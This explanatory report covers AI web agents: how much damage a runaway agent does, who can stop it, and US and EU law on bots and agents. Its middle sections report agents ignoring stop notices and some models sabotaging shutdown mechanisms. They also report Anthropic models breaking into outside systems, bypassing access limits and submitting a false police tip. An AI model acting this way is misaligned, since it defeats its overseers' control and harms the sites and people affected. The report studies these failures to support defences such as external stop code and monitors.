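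A sudden drop in a seller's clicks doesn't by itself show that the clicks were fraudulent. Pearce and colleagues found that honest sellers' clicks could also collapse from one day to the next, for example when an advertiser's budget ran out. Google and White Ops offer a more useful test for new fraud filters. If a filter reduces the measured fraud but the share of ad views that lead to clicks stays the same, the filter probably isn't working, since removing bots that click should lower that share.

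A publisher can test the whole system by sending a declared bot to one of its own pages and checking whether ads appear, whether the ad network's report counts them and whether the final payment includes them. The publisher should tell the network beforehand, keep the number of visits small and make sure the bot never clicks.

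## Stopping an agent that goes wrong

Even a careful operator will sometimes discover that one of its agents has been doing damage. The amount depends mainly on how fast the agent acts and how long it keeps going:

harmful actions = actions per hour × hours until somebody stops it.

### How the damage adds up

Wikipedia normally allows a bot 20 edits a minute. An agent that makes six bad edits a minute makes 8,640 a day. If a volunteer needs two minutes to check and repair each one, a day's damage takes 288 hours to clean up.

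A slow agent can do just as much harm because people are less likely to notice it. An agent that makes ten bad edits a day and goes unnoticed for six weeks makes 420, more than the fast one makes in an hour. Mathbot and FrescoBot kept up one or two reverts a month for more than two years.

It helps to separate the time people take to notice a problem from the time they take to act. Suppose each bad edit has a 1 in 200 chance of being noticed. The agent then makes 200 bad edits on average before anyone notices, whatever its speed. If its operator is asleep and takes another eight hours to stop it, a fast agent will make many more bad edits in that time than a slow one.

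| Speed | Time until somebody notices | Bad edits by then | Bad edits in the next 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten seconds | 33 minutes | 200 | 2,880 |
| One a minute | 3 hours 20 minutes | 200 | 480 |
| Ten a day | 20 days | 200 | About 3 |

In this example, a speed limit greatly reduces the damage done while somebody tries to reach the operator, but it doesn't reduce the 200 edits made before anyone notices the problem. For the slow agent, better monitoring would help much more than a faster response, which would prevent almost no damage. Raising the chance of noticing each edit to 1 in 20 would cut the 200 edits to 20.

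The calculation treats all actions alike, so it is a poor guide when a single action, such as publishing a false accusation, can do serious harm. In such cases the operator has to prevent the action, because stopping the agent afterwards is too late.

### Who can stop it

Four parties can stop an agent, and each has different information about it.

| Who | What they can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
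| Operator | End the program and cancel its passwords | May not know that anything is wrong |
| Site | Block the account or address | Protects only that site |
| Hosting company or network | Disconnect the machine | The operator can move elsewhere |
| Model's developer | Refuse the operator's requests to the model | The operator can switch models |

The operator has the most control, but the site is often better placed to see the damage, and either may not notice it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the activity.

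A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off all of an operator's agents that use it, wherever they are. But the developer sees the text going to and from the model, which may not reveal what happened on a website. If the operator switches between companies' models, as the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh did, each developer sees even less of what the agent does. A developer also can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

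### Why cutting off a host works only for a time

Spam botnets are a hard test of outside intervention because their operators wanted to keep them running. In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a hosting company whose servers directed several of the largest spam botnets. By most estimates, spam worldwide fell by more than half almost at once, but it was back near its old level by the following spring. The malicious software was still on the hijacked computers, so the spammers only needed new servers to direct them.

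Later takedowns had mixed results. The click-fraud botnet ZeroAccess was running again about three months after Microsoft and Europol seized its servers. The takedown of the advertising fraud operation 3ve also included arrests, which probably made it harder to rebuild. 3ve's bid requests fell suddenly, but that is not evidence that the effect lasted.

An agent is easier to move than a botnet. Its program, instructions and passwords can fit on a laptop, so an operator can restart it at another hosting company within minutes. Disconnecting the machine it runs on is still useful when nobody can find the operator. An operator whose agent went wrong by accident has no reason to restart it unchanged. If the operator is hostile, the interruption gives sites time to cancel the agent's accounts and payment companies time to cut off its money.

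### Asking an agent to leave or stop

Unlike an ordinary bot, a language-model agent can read a request to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether agents comply. In the main experiments, agents controlled a server by typing commands, so the results are only indirect evidence of how agents behave on websites.

In the first kind of test, an agent had to find out how much disk space was free on a server. It had a working login, but when it connected, it received a notice that automated access was prohibited and that AI agents should disconnect and tell their operators. In the second kind, the agent was partway through a longer check of the server when it received a notice to stop at once.

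| Test | Model | Runs in which the agent complied |
|---|---|---|
| Leave on arrival | GPT-4o mini | 20 of 20 |
| Leave on arrival | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 |
| Leave on arrival | GPT-4o | 15 of 20 |
| Leave on arrival | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 |
| Stop in mid-task | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 0 of 40 |
| Stop in mid-task, repeated | GPT-4o mini | 0 of 20 |
| Stop in mid-task, repeated | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 of 20 |

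A fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, read the notice on arrival in only three of 20 runs, and continued in all three. Without the notice, the models completed the disk check in 98 of 100 runs, so the notice made the others leave.

An agent that would normally leave when a server asks it to may stay if its operator says it has permission. In a smaller test, GPT-4o left in all five runs without such a claim, but continued in four of five when its instructions said that the server's owner had authorised the check. Continuing is reasonable if the claim is true, but the model had no way to verify it.

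Milder notices had very little effect. Agents asked to slow down behaved much like agents that were not asked, and in 100 runs no agent passed a warning on to its operator. The request to slow down was a weak test, because Gemini usually finished the task with a single command and so had nothing to space out.

Whether an agent stopped mid-task depended more on its model than on whether it noticed the request. In half of the 40 runs, Munirathinam put the stop notice at the end of a command's output, and the agents never mentioned it. In the other half, the notice was a message in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it every time but still finished the job. Gemini, by contrast, usually stopped even when the notice was in the output, though it had been the least willing of the four models to leave on arrival. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent that obeys one kind of request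 will obey the other.

These were small experiments on short tasks. With 20 runs, Gemini's true rate of stopping could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The two OpenAI models ran about two and a half more commands on average. Those commands only read information, so the models may have been finishing up rather than resisting. Continuing like this would matter much more if an agent had 500 emails left to send. Munirathinam cautions that a longer task could change the result in either direction.

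The models are also old. A further test, on a simulated task, included the newer Claude Sonnet 5. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, but the other five models stopped in only eight of their 100 runs combined, and none stopped in more than five of its 20. None of these models is among the strongest now, so an operator has to test the model it uses.

Some models have sabotaged the mechanism meant to shut them down, which is worse than ignoring a request. Munirathinam cites work by Schlatter and colleagues, who warned models in the middle of a task that their computer would shut down before they could finish. Several models sabotaged the shutdown, in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow it.

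### Making the stop independent of the model

An operator can stop an agent without relying on the model, because the model can act only through the software around it. In the simulated task, Munirathinam added code that checked the result of every action for a stop notice and, if it found one, ended the run before the model's next turn. This worked in all 120 runs across six models. When stopping was left to the same models, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs and took 195 further actions in total.

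The perfect score follows from the design, as Munirathinam acknowledges, because the model has no chance to continue. The test was still useful for checking that the code worked with the ways six models call tools, including several actions at once. The code also never ended any of the 60 runs that contained no stop notice.

An agent that obeys any stop notice it finds on the open web would be easy to abuse. Somebody could post the notice in a forum comment and shut down every agent that read the page. Under a better rule, a notice on a website would end only the agent's work on that site, and a complete shutdown would require a command through the operator's own system.

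Ending the model's run may not end everything it started, such as the two background programs that the agent Ash left running. To stop an agent completely, the operator also has to end any such programs, empty any queue of unsent messages and cancel the agent's passwords and access keys. Cancelling the passwords and keys also protects against a copy of the agent that the operator has forgotten.

Software can also stop an agent without waiting for a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that the company added after its models broke into outside systems. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The monitor responds almost immediately to behaviour it detects, but it would probably not stop an agent from doing something foolish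 on a website it has permission to use.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form as if it might know something about one of the cases.

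The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after it was submitted. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. It had also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic informed those agencies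 and the White House.

Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. It attributed most of them to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The police took the matter more seriously. They said such cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators", and called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

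Anthropic seems right that the tip did little damage, but that was because the website sorted it into spam, which Anthropic had not arranged. A more convincing tip might have taken up a detective's time or raised a family's hopes. The police are also right to complain about the delay. If the tip had reached an investigator, the investigator would have learned 81 days late that a machine had made it up, the one fact that would have ended the inquiry.

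The tip also doesn't look much like persistence. The model had to invent a task for a random page and perform it, and when a page has a form, the obvious task is to fill it in. Blocking all submissions in code, or using a saved copy of the page instead of the live one, would have prevented the tip whatever the model decided.

In the cases that came from persistence, the task can be part of the problem. In August, Anthropic had advised outside testers to confirm that every task was solvable, because agents that can't finish a task often look for another way to do it. Agents on the open web will always meet some impossible tasks, such as buying a ticket to a sold-out show. Their operators should accept an honest report of failure as a result, rather than retrying until the agent succeeds.

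*Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the new cases during a review that began in July. The company has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also covers this step. Tests on saved pages reveal less about how an agent will behave on the live web, but the measure is sensible for a company that has just learned how long its agents' mistakes can go unnoticed.

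One of the earlier break-ins took even longer to find. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it only in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model read, wrote and did) but missed some in which the model had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. At a minute each, those would take one person more than 75 years of full-time work, so Claude reviewed them. The search found no further incidents as serious as the four already known.

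### What to arrange before launch

An operator can't add most of these safeguards during an emergency, so the following five should be in place before the first agent starts.

1. Limits on actions. Code outside the model should cap the number of edits, messages and forms that the whole fleet can submit, and pause the fleet when it reaches the cap. A limit of 500 edits a day would stop the fast agent in the first example after 83 minutes, even if nobody had noticed it. A cap doesn't help when one action is too many, as in Philadelphia, so the code should block forms addressed to police or emergency services unless a person approves them.
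2. Logs that the agent can't change. The software that sends each request should record it, together with the reply, on a system the agent can't write to. Anthropic could find the January break-in seven months later only because it had kept the transcripts. Somebody also has to check the logs. Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and after the fact. A random check of one run in a hundred would miss a single false tip 99 times out of 100, so a program should search all the logs for submitted forms and for attempts to get around a refusal.
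3. A contact who answers. In the first example, eight hours without an answer allowed 2,880 more bad edits. Whoever receives complaints needs the authority to stop the fleet without asking anyone else. A hobbyist who can't be available at night can simply schedule the agents for the daytime. The operator should also contact the people affected as soon as it finds a mistake, even if the investigation isn't finished, since they may be relying on false information.
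4. A tested stop. A change to the code apparently disabled TomWikiAssist's stop phrase, so the operator should repeat the test after every change to the code, model or instructions, and do it while the agents are busy. The test succeeds if no further request leaves the system, including from background programs. It is worth timing as well, because that time is part of the damage calculation.
5. A way to undo. For each edit, the operator should store the previous version and the number of the new one, so that restoring a page doesn't erase anyone's later work. Reversing 8,640 edits at Wikipedia's usual limit of 20 a minute takes more than seven hours, and the volunteers should know about it beforehand so that they don't mistake the repair for a second attack. Nobody can take back an email or a police tip in this way. The software can hold such messages for 15 minutes before sending them, which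 gives a monitor or a person a chance to cancel them.

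## Deciding who answers for what an agent does

Even after an operator stops an agent and undoes as much of the damage as possible, someone may still have lost money. A court can't fine a program, so it has to decide which of the people and companies behind the agent is responsible. American courts have been making these decisions about bots since 2000, mostly under laws written for other purposes.

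### Bots as trespassers

In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered a company with 22 employees whose website let people search more than a hundred auction sites at once. About 69% of the items in its database came from eBay. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to query its site only when a user ran a search, which would have put less load on eBay's servers. Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl the whole site and keep a copy. After licence talks failed, eBay blocked 169 IP addresses, but Bidder's Edge kept crawling the site through proxy servers, which hid where its requests came from.

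eBay sued for trespass to chattels, an old civil wrong that consists of interfering with someone's movable property, in this case servers. It had trouble showing any damage. The bot made about 100,000 requests a day, which eBay put at between 1.11% and 1.53% of the load on its listing servers, and eBay could not point to a single disruption. It compared the bot to an army of 100,000 robots sent into a competitor's shop each day to check prices. Judge Ronald Whyte replied that these robots would make up less than 2% of the customers and nobody would see them.

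He still ordered Bidder's Edge to stop, because other companies would otherwise do the same and their combined load could harm eBay. By eBay's figures, roughly 65 to 90 companies sending as much traffic as Bidder's Edge would have matched all of the site's other traffic.

The companies settled in 2001, so no appeals court reviewed the order. Two years later, the California Supreme Court made such claims harder to win. In *Intel v. Hamidi*, it decided that a former employee who sent unwanted emails to Intel's staff had not trespassed, because the emails did not damage or impair the company's computers. An agent that fetches a few pages is therefore unlikely to be trespassing in California. An operator whose agents take a site down is in a weaker position than Bidder's Edge was, because the site's owner can show actual harm.

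### Public pages and the contract behind them

hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017 and tried to block it, relying on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. That law punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and it allows victims to sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year.

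In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, sided with hiQ. Fenwick's *HiQ Labs Scrapes by Again* explains that LinkedIn had never restricted access to the public profiles, so it could not revoke permission just by sending a letter and attempting a block. The judges also read the law narrowly because it carries criminal penalties. Proskauer's *Taking Cue from the Supreme Court's Van Buren Decision* notes that hiQ had raised "at least serious questions", which was enough for a temporary order. The court did not finally decide that scraping public pages is legal, although lawyers often cite the case for that.

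hiQ then lost under contract law. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that the trial court found it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended in December 2022 with a judgment of $500,000 against hiQ and a permanent ban.

But a contract binds only those who agree to it. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit the data company Bright Data from scraping public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. Whether an agent logs in therefore matters legally, because the account's owner has normally accepted the site's terms.

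### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that AI products were not allowed to use its store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise it. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the barrier. Amazon sued in November under the federal hacking law and a similar Californian one.

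Amazon mainly argued that a customer's permission is not enough, because the store belongs to Amazon. It compared Perplexity to a trespasser who uses "code rather than a lockpick", as Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports. In a letter before the lawsuit, Amazon (2025) also complained that the hidden agent interfered with its security work and made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* adds the objection that Amazon has to filter out agents' views before it charges advertisers.

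Perplexity argued that the user, not its AI assistant, was visiting Amazon. It compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Amazon replied that Perplexity had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Civil liberties groups supported Perplexity's reading of the law for a different reason. The Knight Institute warns in *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that Amazon's interpretation would also discourage journalists and researchers who collect information with automated tools.

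The trial court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit threw it out on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on the route of each request:

1. The assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
2. Those servers send back instructions on where to go next.
3. The user's own browser sends the request to Amazon.

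On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so it was the user who accessed Amazon's servers. The assistant could not have broken the law either, because the law applies to "whoever" gains access and the assistant is "a tool, not a person". The judges were also concerned that Amazon's theory could turn ordinary customers into criminals. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that they found Amazon's evidence of harm weak.

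In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the same court had held liable a company whose own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook. Many agents likewise run in their operator's cloud and contact sites directly, so the August ruling may not protect them. The distinction has the awkward side effect of favouring agents that run on the user's own machine, which are the hardest for sites to distinguish from the user.

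The court wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It left other claims open and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. On 10 September it refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has returned to the trial court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September, relying on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. Evidence that those servers contacted Amazon's would undermine the August ruling.

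Even if the ruling stands, Perplexity could lose on other grounds. In a comment published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce seats. Goldman understood that the brokers ran the software themselves with some continuing help from RMG, an arrangement similar to the one between Perplexity and its users.

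A co-founder of Bidder's Edge had noticed the same problem in 1997. He wrote that a company repeatedly using a tool to check a site for profit was quite different from customers using one.

### The legal force of robots.txt

No general American law requires bots to obey robots.txt. Publishers have tried to enforce it through copyright law, which prohibits getting around a technical measure that effectively controls access to a work. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York ruled that robots.txt is not such a measure, in the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI. He compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, which doesn't control access to the lawn.

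The file can still matter as evidence. If a site's terms tell bots to follow it, anyone who has accepted those terms may breach a contract by ignoring it. The file also makes it harder for an operator to claim it didn't know what the site's owner wanted. But one trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, and this part of the law could change quickly.

In the European Union, robots.txt has more legal force, though mainly against copying for data analysis and AI training. The 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has appropriately reserved that right. For material on the web, the reservation normally has to be machine-readable. A company that copies pages despite a valid reservation infringes copyright unless it has another legal basis.

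Courts are still deciding what counts as a valid objection to copying by bots. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled against a publisher whose robots.txt listed several AI bots but not the one it was suing over. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg found that a photo agency's objection, written in ordinary English in its terms of use, had not been machine-readable in 2021. Language models can now read ordinary English, so the same objection might count against a company that copies the site today.

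The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. This duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Signatories to the accompanying code of practice commit more specifically to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt when they collect training data. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act and show how it does so.

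None of this settles whether a shopping agent may open a product page that robots.txt closes to it. The agent isn't collecting training data, and the EU rules on data mining barely address a visit that ends in an order. European site owners would more likely rely on their terms of use. The EU's highest court allowed this in 2015, when it ruled that the airline Ryanair could restrict copying of its flight data by contract even if copyright law didn't protect the database.

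### Laws aimed at what the bot does

Legislators have had an easier task than the courts when they banned specific conduct, because such a law doesn't need to define who "accesses" a server.

| Law | Main rule | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| CAN-SPAM Act (US, in force since 2004) | Commercial email needs honest headers and subject lines, a postal address and a way to opt out | The sender, and a business that pays or induces someone else to send |
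| BOTS Act (US, 2016) | No getting around controls that enforce a ticket seller's purchase limits or its order of sale | The buyer, and some resellers who knew or should have known |
| California's bot disclosure law (in force since July 2019) | No hiding that a bot is artificial in order to deceive people into a purchase or influence their vote | The person using the bot |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act (August 2026) | People must learn that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | The company that supplies the AI system |

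Article 50 also requires suppliers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video to mark the output in a form machines can detect. Organisations that use AI must label deepfakes, and must label text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The rules are only four months old, so there is no useful evidence yet on whether they work.

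The older laws have a mixed record. CAN-SPAM did not stop the Storm botnet from sending its pharmacy advertisements four years after the law took effect. The law works better against companies that regulators can identify and fine. In 2024 the security camera company Verkada agreed to pay $2.95 million, partly because its marketing emails had no proper way to opt out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which brought the case, called that its largest penalty under the Act.

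The FTC announced its first three BOTS Act cases in January 2021, more than four years after the law passed. It won $31 million in penalties against ticket brokers in New York, but the amount fell to about $3.7 million because they couldn't pay. In August 2025 the FTC sued a broker in Maryland that it accused of using thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to buy hundreds of thousands of tickets. The FTC has brought few other cases since the first three, probably too few to deter a broker who expects a large profit.

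California's law seems to have had even less effect, and cases enforcing it are hard to find. A prosecutor has to prove that the user meant to mislead people about the bot's identity and to deceive them about the content of its messages. The AI accounts that argued with people on Reddit posed as human, but they weren't selling anything or campaigning in an election, so the law probably wouldn't have covered them.

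Each law also leaves gaps for agents. CAN-SPAM mainly concerns advertising and permits a first message without consent, so it would not have prevented the thank-you note to Rob Pike. The BOTS Act applies regardless of how many tickets someone buys, so a fan's agent that solves a CAPTCHA protecting the queue may break the law even if the fan wants only two seats. No court seems to have ruled on this.

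### A bargain that goes wrong

Suppose Maya asks an agent to find a bargain on a 27-inch monitor. She has an account with a shop whose terms prohibit automated purchases. The agent logs in, ignores the terms and orders a 24-inch monitor for $140. The shop does not accept returns on it.

Maya probably has to pay the shop. Nearly every American state has adopted a model law on electronic transactions that lets software form a contract even if no person reviews the order. She could argue that she asked the agent to find a monitor, not to buy one. If a human assistant had placed the order, a court would ask whether the shop had good reason to believe the assistant could buy on her behalf. How that test applies to software is unsettled, but an order from her own account with her saved card looks much like permission.

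The same model law lets a person cancel some mistaken orders if the shop's system gave them no chance to correct the error. That rule was written for people who press the wrong key when using someone else's software, and it is unclear whether it covers a mistake by a buyer's own agent. Even if it does, a confirmation page would probably defeat the claim, even if only the agent saw it. In the EU, Maya could usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, whatever the shop's return policy, though she might have to pay the postage.

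She has also broken the shop's terms, which she accepted when she opened the account. The shop could close the account, but it would gain little by suing her, since one order from an agent costs it almost nothing.

Maya could also try to hold the operator responsible because the agent did something she hadn't requested, but the operator's terms may limit what it owes her. American courts are also reluctant to award damages for negligence when someone has lost only money. Her case is stronger if the operator advertised that the agent always asks before buying. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, so the operator couldn't use that defense there.

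The shop might sue the operator too. The Ninth Circuit's ruling makes a hacking claim unlikely to succeed if the agent ran in Maya's browser, but the question is open if it ran in the operator's cloud. The shop could also claim that the operator induced Maya to break her contract, or that the operator accepted the terms itself. The August ruling left claims of these kinds undecided.

The model's developer is further removed from the purchase. If it only supplied the model to the operator, it has no contract with Maya or the shop, and it may never have known that the agent could spend money. A new EU directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for defects without proving negligence. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not a disappointing purchase. No country has settled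 whether a model is defective because it sometimes misreads an instruction.

The shop is responsible if its page gave the wrong screen size, and it is also responsible for its own software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. By the same reasoning, a shop whose sales agent promises Maya's agent a 27-inch screen should have to keep the promise. Nobody yet knows how courts will treat a shop that detects an agent, lets it order anyway and later relies on its ban on agents.

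### Operator or developer

In a case like Maya's, the operator should usually pay first, because it decides whether the agent may spend money, sets the limit and can require confirmation. It also sees losses too small for any one customer to pursue. If a fleet makes 100,000 purchases a day and one in a thousand goes wrong at an average cost of $50, customers lose $5,000 a day in total. Hardly anyone will sue over $50, but an operator that had to refund $5,000 a day would soon have good reason to fix the fault. Wikipedia's bot policy also makes the operator responsible, and it works partly because volunteers know whom to ask.

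The best argument for holding the developer liable is that some faults come from the model and recur in every product that uses it. A thousand operators would each have to discover that a model tends to ignore the word "find", while its developer could correct the fault once for all of them. Developers are also more likely than operators to be identifiable and able to pay. The New York ticket brokers couldn't pay most of their penalties, and the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh stayed anonymous.

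But a developer that had to pay for any harm its customers cause would have good reason to inspect their instructions and refuse small or unfamiliar operators. It also can't control how people use a model that anyone can download. A narrower rule would avoid much of this. The operator would compensate the people affected, then recover the money from the developer if the developer had misdescribed the model or hidden a fault it knew about. When one company builds both the model and the agent, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, the rule doesn't need to separate the two roles.

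### Private gatekeeping or public law

On the evening of 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, without waiting for the courts. Meta had refused to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating terms the customers had accepted. Constantin reports that Amazon alleges that Muse fails to identify itself and stores customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

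Blocking an agent is much faster than going to court. Ten months after Amazon sued Perplexity, the courts had decided only whether a temporary ban should apply, and a small shop could not have afforded to get even that far. It makes sense that site owners should be able to block an agent that hides its identity or harms customers. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

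The weakness of private gatekeeping is that a site has a stake in which agents it excludes. Amazon offers its own shopping assistants, so it benefits when customers can't use a rival's. A dominant shop might also want to exclude an agent because it helps customers compare prices across shops. Goldman fears that there will be so many contracts that people risk breaking the law if they don't research their permission to visit each site. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support an owner who has clearly stated their wishes, and he doubts that there is an easy answer.

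Contracts and technical blocks suit most of these disputes better than hacking law, which can make a customer criminally liable. Public law should limit how sites use contracts and blocks. It could require agents to identify themselves when they buy or post, and the largest platforms to explain each ban and allow appeals. The hardest case would be a large shop that allows its own agent but bans every competitor's, even those that identify themselves and do no harm. That is a question for competition law, and the rulings on trespass and hacking offer little help.
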